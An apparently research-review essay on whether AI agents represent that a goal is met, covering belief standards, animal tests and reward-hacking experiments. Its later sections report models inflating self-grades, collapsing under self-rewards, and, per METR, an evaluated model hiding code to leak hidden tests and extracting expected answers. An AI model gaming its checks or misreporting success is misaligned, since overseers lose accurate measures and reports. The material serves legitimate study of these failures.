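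Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict a system's behaviour. An observer can use physics, assume that each part works as designed, or assume that the system acts rationally on its beliefs and desires. On his account, a system has a belief if attributing it captures a pattern in the system's behaviour that the first two methods miss. Dennett accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would have beliefs. When two attributions predict equally well, he thinks there may be no fact about which is correct.

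The three accounts give different verdicts on whether these robots believe that the lamp is on:

| Robot | Stored representation | Dispositions | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| It records "lamp on" after looking, and uses the record to stop, report and decide whether to try again | yes | yes | yes |
| It keeps an accurate record of the lamp, but a timer ends the search and sends a fixed message | no, because the record has no role | no | no |
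| It behaves like the robot that uses its record, but through many separate triggers, none of which stands for the lamp | no | yes | yes |
| It presses once, stops and reports "done" | no | in between | no, because "presses once, then stops" predicts more |

The accounts differ most on the robot with many triggers. It might have one learned response to a bright shade, another to a glow on the wall and another to being thanked, and a large trained network could work like this. On Dennett's account, this robot believes that the lamp is on. Requiring belief then means requiring only competent behaviour in a wide enough range of rooms, which someone who thinks a signal is enough can accept. On the representational account, the robot is a counterexample to the belief requirement, unless such robots turn out to fail in some situations.

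A belief-like confirmation that a goal is met is a representation with a role, so it falls under the more demanding account of belief. That demand seems reasonable for an owner who has to trust the robot in a new house. If the robot has only a collection of triggers, she has no reason to expect it to behave correctly in a room that matches none of them.

### Four standards for language models

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for judging whether a state inside a language model is belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and none is enough alone. They look inside the model because the usual behavioural methods don't suit it. For example, one can find out which of two events a person thinks more likely by asking her to choose one and promising her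 a dollar if it happens. A model cannot receive the dollar and might not care about it, but researchers can read and change any part of its network.

Accuracy means that what researchers read from the state is usually true, on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Otherwise the supposed beliefs would not help explain why the model does well. But other properties coincide with truth in any practical set of examples. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier tested a probe that was over 80% accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

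To test a reading of "the task is done", a researcher would compare it with whether the lamp is actually lit. If 95% of runs succeed, a reading that is stuck at "done" is 95% accurate, so the test needs many failed runs. The failures also need to vary, because in ordinary runs a lit lamp coincides with the arm having finished its movement, the run having gone on for a while, and a grader being likely to approve, and the reading could be tracking any of these instead.

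Readings are coherent if they obey the rules of logic and probability and stay the same when a sentence is reworded. The probabilities of "the lamp is on" and "the lamp is not on" should add up to 1. If an agent gives each of a job's five parts a 0.95 chance of being done, it should give the whole job a chance of about 0.77, assuming the parts fail independently. To be 95% sure of the whole job, it would need a reason to think that failures occur together. Coherence does not identify a belief either, since readings for "a grader would say that the lamp is on" can be just as coherent as readings for "the lamp is on".

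Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs also have to fit together over time. Some such condition seems unavoidable for the belief that a goal is met. A robot that has turned away from the lit lamp should keep representing the lamp as lit until it gets evidence of a change.

Uniformity means that the same method of reading beliefs works across topics. The evidence for language models is mixed. Many researchers look for a "truth direction", a pattern of activations that distinguishes true sentences from false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein cite an experiment by Marks and Tegmark in which this direction seemed to differ even between affirmative and negated sentences about cities. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that some models have no consistent truth direction, but that more capable ones represent truth more consistently across negation. *Testing the Limits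 of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) cites a finding that probes trained on one task fail on others but improve when trained on more than 40 varied datasets.

For completion, uniformity means that one reading works for a lamp, a sink of dishes and a computer program. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic standard, because a model that fails it might still track the truth in a piecemeal way that people cannot easily read. Such a model would be hard to monitor but might still stop at the right time.

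Use means that the model relies on an internal state as one would rely on a belief when deciding what to output. Researchers can test this by changing the state. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If someone shifts its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then picks the newspaper, this is evidence that it uses the representation.

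A researcher could push the lamp robot's internal state towards "off" while the lamp is lit. If the state is a belief, the robot should then look again or try the switch, and its report should change. If only the moment of stopping changes, the state is little more than a completion signal. The test is harder when the robot's aims are unknown, because a robot that aimed to deceive its owner would give the opposite report from the same belief.

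The learned value of stopping meets some of these standards and fails others. It rises and falls with the evidence about the lamp, and the robot uses it to decide when to stop. But it also depends on the reward. If a lit kitchen lamp earns two points, the value can exceed 1, which a probability cannot, so it fails coherence. If a lit hall lamp earns only one point, the same value means different things in the two rooms, so it also fails uniformity. Dividing the value by the points each lamp earns would fix both problems.

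Conversely, a state that a probe can read correctly in every room and for every wording meets every standard except use if nothing in the robot depends on it. (Whether real agents have such unused records of success is an empirical question.)

Herrmann and Levinstein compare their standards with Harding's, which require that a representation could in principle be wrong. They consider this requirement redundant for beliefs, but it is a quick way to check whether a completion signal could be a belief. For example, a state that represents the lamp as on is mistaken if the bulb is dead, while a timer that has run out is not mistaken about anything.

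### Newer tests and objections

Herrmann and Levinstein distrusted behavioural evidence partly because the models they had in mind did little but produce text. Smolin and Wilder (2026) show in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that text can still reveal a lot if one asks enough questions. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they requested 16 outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets.

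Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model in which one hidden number per case, interpreted as a degree of belief, has to account for all 16 outputs. They estimated that number from some outputs and used it to predict the others. For highly capable AI models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models. Adding a second hidden number did not improve them. For the most capable models, the method also worked in a setting they had not used to fit it.

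This is close to Dennett's account turned into a measurement. To apply it to the lamp robot, one could ask the robot how likely the lamp is to be on, let it choose between stopping and looking again, and offer it bets at various odds. If one number predicted all its responses, that would be fairly good evidence that it acts as if it has a belief about the lamp. But Smolin and Wilder tested separate decisions about cases described in text, which is different from registering success during a long task.

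They also found that a model's estimated belief changes as it reasons, so it can be useful to assign a belief to one running instance instead of to the whole model. This is probably the only sensible choice for "the task is done", since one instance of a model may have finished its task while another hasn't.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) tests how deeply a model believes a false fact that researchers have planted in it. The criteria are whether the model applies the belief generally, keeps it when challenged, and represents it internally as it does other beliefs. Training on synthetic documents did well on all three. Telling the model the fact in its prompt, or editing the network directly, had shallower or less reliable effects. This may matter for beliefs about whether a task is complete, because an agent usually learns how its current task is going from its input, not from training. The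 criterion about challenges also needs care, because an agent should give up such a belief when it sees good evidence against it. A robot that believes the lamp is on should keep that belief if its owner merely sounds doubtful, but drop it if it sees that the room is dark.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a problem for any method that infers beliefs from behaviour. Observers can infer an animal's beliefs from what it does because its drives, such as hunger and fear, are fairly obvious. It is much less clear what a language model wants, if it wants anything. Similarly, a robot that stops in the dark and reports "done" might want the lamp lit and wrongly believe that it is, or it might know that the lamp is off and want only approval. An agent that acts at least provides actions to check its words against, which a model that only talks does not.

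The content of a belief can also be unclear. In an example from the same paper, someone says he left his keycard at home, which doesn't settle whether he believes he left it on the bed. An agent's state of "task done" might mean that the lamp is on or that a grader would accept the result. Only cases in which the grader is wrong would distinguish the two. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested seems to have acted on beliefs about what a grader would accept.

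A more basic objection is that AI systems have no minds and so cannot believe anything. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses this objection and treats finding out whether such systems have genuine mental states as a separate project. The objection has little bearing on whether a robot stops at the right time, because that depends on what its internal states do, whether or not they belong to a mind.

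### The devaluation test

Researchers who study animal learning cannot ask a rat what it believes, so they developed behavioural tests. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* credits Dickinson and Balleine with defining an action as goal-directed if it depends on both knowledge of what the action causes and the current value of that outcome. Habits do not depend on either the knowledge or the value.

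*Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* describes a typical test of value. Rats learn in separate sessions to press one lever for food pellets and another for a sugar solution. The experimenters then let them have as much as they want of one reward, say the pellets. Finally, the rats get both levers together for the first time, and neither delivers anything. They press the sugar lever more than the pellet lever.

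The levers deliver no food in the last stage, so that the rats cannot learn anything new about them from it. To prefer the sugar lever, a rat has to combine what it learned earlier about which food each lever gives with its present lack of appetite for pellets. If training had only made the rat more likely to press each lever, it would have no reason to treat them differently.

The companion test changes what the action causes. The experimenters begin to deliver the food whether or not the animal presses, and the animal then presses less, as *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* reports both tests on the same rats, which had learned two different actions.

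The lamp robot could take similar tests. Suppose it has learned that one switch lights the lamp and another starts a fan, and its owner says that she is cold. If the robot's actions are goal-directed, it should avoid the fan switch at once, without first having to press it and go unrewarded. The lever network without inputs would fail any such test because it cannot receive any information about the current value of an outcome. For the companion test, the owner could put the lamp on a timer that lights it at dusk whatever the robot does, and see whether the robot stops going to the switch.

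Passing these tests would not show that the robot registers success. The rats receive no food in the final stage, so they have no success to register. The test measures what they expect an action to bring and how much they want it. The earlier stage, in which they eat pellets until they no longer want them, is closer to meeting a goal. A bodily signal of fullness could have ended that desire without any belief about pellets. The result therefore fits a mixed account, in which a signal sets the value of an outcome and knowledge about the world determines which action to take.

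A test of whether a robot believes its goal is met would keep the value it places on a lit lamp fixed and vary the evidence that the lamp is lit. If the owner turns on the lamp before the robot arrives, the robot should stop even though it never pressed anything. If she unplugs the lamp while the robot is watching, it should start again. If it learns after leaving the room that the bulb has blown, it should correct its report. A robot that tracks only its own movements would fail in all three cases.

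### Networks trained only to predict reward

Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, asked whether a network that learns only to predict reward comes to represent a belief state. They simulated a task from earlier experiments with mice, in which a liquid reward follows an odour after 1.2 to 2.8 seconds. In one version the reward always comes, and in the other it comes in 90% of trials.

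In the version with omissions, the probability that a reward is on its way starts at 0.9 after the odour and falls as time passes without one. At the point by which half of the rewards would have arrived, it is

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.82

and after 2.8 seconds it is 0.

Hennig and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one moment to the next. At each step the network received only the odour, the reward or nothing, and it was trained only to predict future reward. They then looked for the best way to estimate, from the networks' activity, the 25 probabilities that make up the full belief state in this task. After training, the activity accounted for 61% of the variation in these probabilities in the version of the task without omissions, up from 38% before training, and 67% in the version with omissions, up from 41%.

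This is good evidence that training on reward can produce belief-like states, but not that an agent needs them. Networks with only two units predicted value accurately, although their activity was much less belief-like. Researchers could also read the belief state well from some untrained networks with carefully chosen starting weights, so a successful reading does not show that training created the representation.

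Timing better distinguished the trained networks from the untrained ones. A correct belief state takes longer to settle after an odour than after a reward, because the animal has to wait until the last moment the reward could come. Every trained network showed this difference. The best untrained networks took about 200 steps to settle after either event, whereas the correct belief state settles about 15 steps after an odour in the version of the task with omissions.

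None of this shows a belief that a goal has been met. The networks took no actions and had no goal, and they received the reward as an input, so they never had to infer that it had come. Whether or not the reward came, a network's activity usually returned to the same state of waiting for the next odour. That is correct for this task, because the outcome of one trial does not help predict the next, but it means the network kept no lasting record of whether the trial had succeeded.

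In another task, each block of five trials had either small or large rewards, so one reward helped to predict the next. The networks distinguished the two kinds of block between trials. Training on value thus seems to preserve a record of past rewards when that record helps to predict later ones. If a lamp robot's reward ends once the lamp comes on, training does not encourage it to keep such a record. Rewarding it for stopping only when the lamp is lit, or for an accurate report, would encourage it to keep one.

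### Agents that can pursue many goals

Hennig and colleagues suggest that an explicit belief state may be more useful to an animal that pursues different goals in the same environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *General agents contain world models*, that an agent which does well enough at a wide range of goals must have learned how its actions change the world.

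Their agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as lighting the hall lamp and then the kitchen lamp, or a choice between such sequences. The depth n is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence. The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one, so that with δ = 0.1 it succeeds at least 90% as often. Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another state. If the agent meets this standard for all goals up to depth n, where n is more than 1, its choices determine an estimate of P whose error is at most

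√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a switch works 80% of the time and δ is 0.1. The agent's choices reveal this probability to within about 0.19 for n = 11 and about 0.06 for n = 101. An agent that fails often can also reveal an accurate model if it can handle long enough sequences of sub-goals.

The estimate in the proof comes from the agent's choices between pairs of goals. Suppose the robot will try the switch ten times, resetting the lamp after each try, and can aim either for more than r successes or for at most r. If the switch works eight times in ten, the first goal has a 68% chance of being met when r = 7, and the second has a 62% chance when r = 8. An ideal agent therefore changes its choice between r = 7 and r = 8, and we can estimate the switch's success rate from where that change occurs. An agent with no information about the switch could not reliably choose correctly.

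The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the transition probabilities never change, and that the agent fully observes the state. A house where a bulb can burn out and nobody replaces it violates the second assumption. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method still worked fairly well for agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

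Richens and colleagues also prove an exception. An agent that only has to achieve its goal with its next action need not have learned these probabilities. For example, it can choose between two switches by knowing which works more often, without knowing how often either works. Under the theorem, an agent of limited skill may also know little about rare events. We can therefore conclude little from the theorem about a robot that has only learned to press one switch and stop.

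A world model of this kind is not a belief that the lamp is on. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's policy contains the model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. To light the hall lamp and then the kitchen lamp, their agent does have to register progress, in the sense that it must act differently once the first lamp is lit. A dispositionalist might count this as part of a belief. But the history the agent receives already includes the fact that the first lamp is lit, so the agent never has to infer it from evidence that could be misleading.

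A world model provides only the prediction step of a belief update, so a robot that sees only part of its world also has to look to find out whether a particular press of a switch worked. The robot could have an exact model of how often each switch works and still report that the lamp is on after a press that failed. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent in a partly observed world would have to learn.

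## What happens when a success signal is optimised

An engineer can train an agent to raise a signal that is high when the goal is met, without first settling what a belief is. If the signal is a reward model's score for a photo of a room, and lit lamps get high scores, a robot should learn to light lamps. Those who think an internal signal is enough can be right only if this works, at least with a good signal. Those who think the agent must represent the goal expect the robot to end up getting high scores while the room stays dark. In experiments, nearly all of them with language models, the agent often learns to meet the goal first and later, in the same training run, learns to get high scores without meeting it.

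### Optimising against a reward model

Developers who want a language model to give answers that people like can't have people read every answer, so they train a reward model to predict people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model on the reward model's scores. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as this optimisation continues. Human judgements were too expensive for this, so they treated the score from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality of an answer. They used its labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the gold score.

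Their simplest method was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score wins. A larger n means harder optimisation. To measure how far this moves the model from where it started, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log(new probability of an answer / old probability)

The average is over the answers that the optimised model gives. If it now gives only a tenth of the answers it used to give, each ten times as often, the KL is log 10, or about 2.3. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of the KL, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in true reward follows

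R = d(a − bd)

where a and b depend on the proxy. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.1. The true reward then peaks at d = 5 and is back to zero at d = 10, while the proxy score keeps rising.

| Answers to choose from | KL | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 2.16 |
| about 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 2.50 |
| about 10⁴⁴ | 100 | 10 | 0 |

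The values of a and b are invented, but the formula has good support. Gao and colleagues chose it using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, where their experiment stopped. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point, because each update builds on the last. In their reinforcement learning experiments, the gold score followed a slightly different formula, d(a − b log d), but it also rose and then fell.

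Ordinary noise in the proxy score would not make the true reward fall. If the proxy score were the true reward plus independent, bell-shaped noise of equal variance, half of any apparent gain would be real, so the true reward would still rise, only more slowly. A fall means that optimisation is finding answers that score well because of the same feature that makes them bad. A grainy camera would only slow the lamp robot's learning, but a picture of a lit lamp taped over the lens would earn it full marks in a dark room.

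Larger proxies and more training data postponed the problem. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Penalising movement away from the original model had the same effect on true reward as stopping optimisation early.

Later work has found the same pattern in some newer methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used as a proxy for true quality.

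Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min(log M, K) )

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL the developer allows. Allowing more KL helps until K is about log M. Beyond that, the data contain nothing more to gain, and further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Data also help very slowly. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000, the range they tested, raises √log M by only 40%.

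To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the predicted dependence on M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, but plain log M explained 99.0%, so that experiment hardly distinguishes the two. With noisy labels, which are closer to what people provide, the fit was about 95–96%. They haven't yet tested the law with human judgements or with a model trained on the proxy.

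### Models that grade their own work

Where possible, developers now replace reward models with automatic checks, such as comparing a final answer with a known solution or running a program's tests. Many tasks have no such check, so developers may be tempted to let the model grade itself. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) studies what happens when that grade becomes the reward.

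They begin with a proof about an agent that sees only part of its world. The designer cares about the state of the world, but the reward depends on what the agent observes. Ordinary work changes the observation only by changing the world. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the proof assumes that:

- some action brings the observed reward to 1, whatever the state of the world;
- ordinary work earns at most r on average at each step, where r is less than 1;
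- the manipulating action is available in every state.

An agent that always manipulates the signal receives a reward of 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. An agent that does one step of ordinary work, with average reward r, and then acts optimally receives at most r + γ/(1 − γ), so its total is at least 1 − r lower. If r is 0.8, each step of ordinary work reduces the agent's return from that step onward by at least 0.2, whatever the value of γ.

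The result depends heavily on its assumptions. This agent always has access to a perfect delusion box, whereas Ring and Orseau's agent had to be fairly confident that one existed before using it. The proof also concerns the best possible policy, which a network in training may never find. But a model that writes an answer, grades it from 0 to 1 and receives the grade as its reward meets the assumptions, because it can always write "1".

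Africa and Ting trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks. The models had to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each task had three versions:

| Version | Does the model grade its answer? | What is the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | no | an outside score |
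| Honest | yes | an outside score |
| Selfgrade | yes | the model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade versions use the same prompts, so any difference between them must come from whether the grade controls the reward. On summaries, Llama's reward in Selfgrade rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in Control. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews in Selfgrade. In Honest, it was about 0.55 for summaries and close to zero or negative for the other two tasks.

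The figure of 0.55 probably exaggerates the models' overconfidence. The outside score for summaries was ROUGE, which counts the words shared with a reference summary, and a good summary can score far below 1. The comparison between the versions doesn't have this problem, and by that comparison the reward accounts for about 0.37 of the inflation.

The training algorithm, REINFORCE, made high grades more frequent, just as it made left pulls more frequent in the two-lever network. This doesn't require the model to have reward as a goal, so Turner could accept all of the experiment's results.

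Mistral still got 75% of its sums right in the Selfgrade version while inflating its grades. The answer itself earned nothing in this version, which counts against Africa and Ting's suggestion that more capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward. Mistral may have been able to do the sums already, or it may have learned through its grades, because a model that gives right answers higher grades gets more reward for them until all its grades are high.

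Separating the grade from the reward removed the models' incentive to inflate the grade, but gave them no incentive to grade accurately. An engineer who wants an accurate grade has to reward accuracy. Suppose the lamp robot gives a grade g, someone else checks the lamp, and the reward is 1 − (g − y)², where y is 1 if the lamp is on and 0 if it is off. If the robot's evidence makes it 70% likely that the lamp is on, the average reward is 0.70 for a grade of 1 and 0.79 for a grade of 0.7. The robot now gets the highest average reward by reporting its actual degree of belief, provided that someone checks the lamp.

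The experiment used small models and about the simplest manipulation possible. Africa and Ting also warn that a model that understands its situation might inflate its grades even when they are separate from the reward, because they affect whether people trust or deploy it.

### A bias towards one's own work

A model's grades of its own work can be wrong even when no one has trained the model to raise them. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write fixes for real software bugs and then rate how likely each fix was to be correct. The software's tests showed which fixes worked. In the baseline, the model rated the fix in a new conversation, where the fix appeared in a user message. In the other conditions, the model rated the fix either in the same reply that contained it or in answer to a follow-up question.

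In the baseline, the ratings separated working from failing fixes almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 for ratings given in response to follow-up questions and 0.89 for ratings in the same reply. At 0.89, if you pair a failing fix with a working one, the failing fix gets the higher rating about 11 times in 100, compared with 1 in 100 for the baseline. The AUROC fell mainly because failing fixes got higher ratings than in the baseline.

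The bias depended on the fix appearing in the model's own part of the conversation, and it was strongest when the model really had written the fix. Telling the model that it had written the fix made little difference. When another model had written the fix, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in every format, so a developer who tests a self-checking agent on stored examples would miss the problem. In a separate test with planted security flaws, the bias made one monitor five times as likely to approve a dangerous change. Moving the work to a new conversation helped, but giving the model more room to reason didn't consistently help. Khullar and colleagues tested only short tasks, so it is unclear how large the bias would be at the end of a long one.

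The model graded the same fix differently depending on where it appeared, which makes it harder to treat a self-grade as a measure of what the model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of coherence requires a belief to stay the same when the wording changes. So either the model's belief about the fix depends on where the fix appears, or the grade reflects something besides the belief.

### Training on confidence and agreement

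Given all this, one would expect training on a model's own judgement to fail quickly, but it can work surprisingly well. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained models on mathematics problems using only a measure of confidence they call self-certainty. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the answer:

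self-certainty = average over steps of KL(uniform ‖ model's probabilities)

With a vocabulary of only two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 would give 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would give 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 would give 1.61. The formula has no term for whether the answer is correct.

The table shows the percentage of questions that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model answered correctly after different kinds of training on the same mathematics problems. The first two tests cover mathematics, and the other two involve code.

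| Reward in training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Matches the known answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Matches the model's most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Training with self-certainty as the reward worked almost as well in mathematics as training with known answers, and better on code, which the training problems did not cover. Some of the gains may have come from learning how to respond rather than how to reason. A smaller model in the same study rose from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but it started so low largely because it produced repetitive nonsense when prompted as a chat assistant. Even so, training on an internal signal improved real performance without anyone checking the answers.

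Zhao and colleagues also found that the method failed when a frozen copy of the original model computed the self-certainty. After about 100 updates, the model in training learned to add a second problem that was already solved to the end of its answer. Its score rose and its accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen in their runs when the model in training computed its own score, because the scorer changed as the model did.

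In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used agreement among a model's own answers as the reward. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 answers to each mathematics problem, and each answer received a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer and 0 otherwise. At its best, this roughly doubled the model's accuracy on new problems. With two of the three training sets, it worked as well as training on known answers. With the third and hardest set, the gain was 75% as large, and accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed.

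After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This maximised its reward, since 32 identical answers always agree. The reward jumped at the moment accuracy fell, so someone who could see only the reward would have thought the model was improving. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping early, but a developer needs a few problems with known answers to know when to stop.

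*Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a similar model that reasoned correctly through a problem but gave "0" as its final answer, because its other attempts would also give "0". The model's written work apparently still contained the information needed for the right answer, but training had made the final answer stop depending on it. An agent could likewise keep an accurate representation of the lamp while its report of success came to depend on something else.

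### How long the gains last

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared five internal rewards, including agreement and self-certainty, and found that tuning the settings for each did not prevent the collapse. All five improved the model and then damaged it. Even with the most stable settings they found, the collapse came after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the training problems.

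The rewards failed in different ways. One reward was the probability the model gave to its whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, and a hundred give about 0.00003, so the model learned to write very short answers. Rewards for low uncertainty per token led it to repeat itself, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. The rewards for agreement and self-certainty deteriorated more slowly.

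He and colleagues attribute both the gains and the collapse to "sharpening", in which training strengthens the model's existing preferences. When the reward is agreement, each complete update multiplies the odds of the most common answer by a fixed factor, whether or not that answer is correct. If the factor is 2.7 and the answer starts with a probability of 0.6, that probability rises to 0.80, then 0.92, then 0.97. Sharpening therefore makes the model more reliable if its most common answers are mostly right, and makes its errors permanent if those answers are mostly wrong.

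They checked this by training a model on 25 problems, one at a time. In 22 cases, training made the model more confident without changing whether its preferred answer was right. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also found that training on self-certainty eventually failed for every model tested, including one specialised in mathematics, where it collapsed after about 200 updates. Training on agreement remained stable only for that model. Zhao and colleagues' claim that a scorer which changes with the model prevents exploitation therefore seems to hold only for limited training.

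### Why wrong labels can still teach

He and colleagues also trained a model on six problems, again one at a time, where the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong. Sharpening doesn't explain why the model then went from wrong answers to right ones on two problems outside the training set.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. A training update adds up the changes computed from hundreds of problems and applies the total to the whole network. In the paper's measurements, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The effect of wrong labels therefore depends on how their errors add up. If 100 wrong labels all push the network in the same direction, the total push is 100 times as large as one of them, but if their directions are unrelated, most of the push cancels and the total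 is only about ten times as large.

Researchers compared updates based on agreement among a model's responses with updates based on known answers, using the same responses for both. For five models with up to 8 billion parameters, the two updates pointed in the same direction after correction for sampling noise. In one model's first batch, the most common answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the agreement-based update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

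They then deliberately corrupted the correct labels. Reversing up to 30% of them at random left the direction of the update unchanged, although in theory a 30% error rate shrinks the update to 40% of its size. Reversing the same share but targeting the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones ruined the direction. Rewards that favour one kind of answer on every problem, including a learned reward model, also did worse. This fits the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues observed, since a proxy that favours a certain style does so on every problem.

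Wilson and colleagues make the best case so far for training on internal signals, but the risk of collapse remains. Each of their comparisons covers a single update, and the run with known answers still performed better in the end. Wilson and colleagues expect trouble when errors are shared across problems or when the model keeps returning to the same problems and errors accumulate. Giving the same answer to every problem is an extreme case of a shared error.

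### When the agent can exploit an outside check

Most of these failures involve a score from a learned model or from the agent itself. An outside check, such as a hidden set of tests, avoids that, but only if the agent cannot get around the check. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, encountered an agent getting around its checks in June 2026, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate the model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time.

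The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic setup. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how one counts such runs:

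| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR judged from other evidence that the model was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

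The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, though both come from the same runs of the same model. A developer who used the raw test results as a reward would be training the next model to cheat. The figures don't show what GPT-5.6 Sol represented while cheating. It may have registered that the intended work hadn't been done, or treated passing the tests as the task. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

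### When a signal tracks success

How well a success signal survives optimisation depends more on whether its errors are related to the agent's actions than on whether it comes from inside or outside the agent. An outside judge who makes random mistakes may be a better teacher than a careful one with a single blind spot that the agent can find. Self-grading is risky because the same network produces the work and the grade, so one mistake can affect both. If a robot told to turn on a lamp mistakes a sunlit shade for a lit one, it will leave the switch alone and record a success.

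The agent's influence over the signal also varies. A model that writes its own grade has complete control, and one that finds a bug in its tests has some. A confident closing message may be enough to sway a language model judge. Ideally, the robot could change the signal only by changing the lamp, which is how Africa and Ting define ordinary work. A separate camera comes close to this if the robot can't reach it or fool it from a distance.

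A signal that is safe under light optimisation can fail under heavy optimisation, even if the agent's weights no longer change. Suppose the bulb is dead and the robot's success detector wrongly reports "on" 5% of the time, independently on each attempt. A robot that keeps trying until the detector reports "on", up to 20 times, will report a false success 64% of the time, compared with 5% if it tries only once. Like best-of-n sampling, this selects for the detector's mistakes. The owner could limit the number of attempts, or require a second kind of evidence before the robot stops.

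Replacing the detector with a belief would not help if training rewarded the robot for a high internal probability that the lamp is on, because that probability would inflate as the self-grades did.

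## Whether agents' reports of completion match the world

Training can inflate the signals an agent uses to judge its own success, but users see only the agent's actions and reports. To measure how often the reports are wrong, researchers check them against separate evidence, such as a database, a simulator's hidden state or a log of the agent's actions.

### False success in customer service

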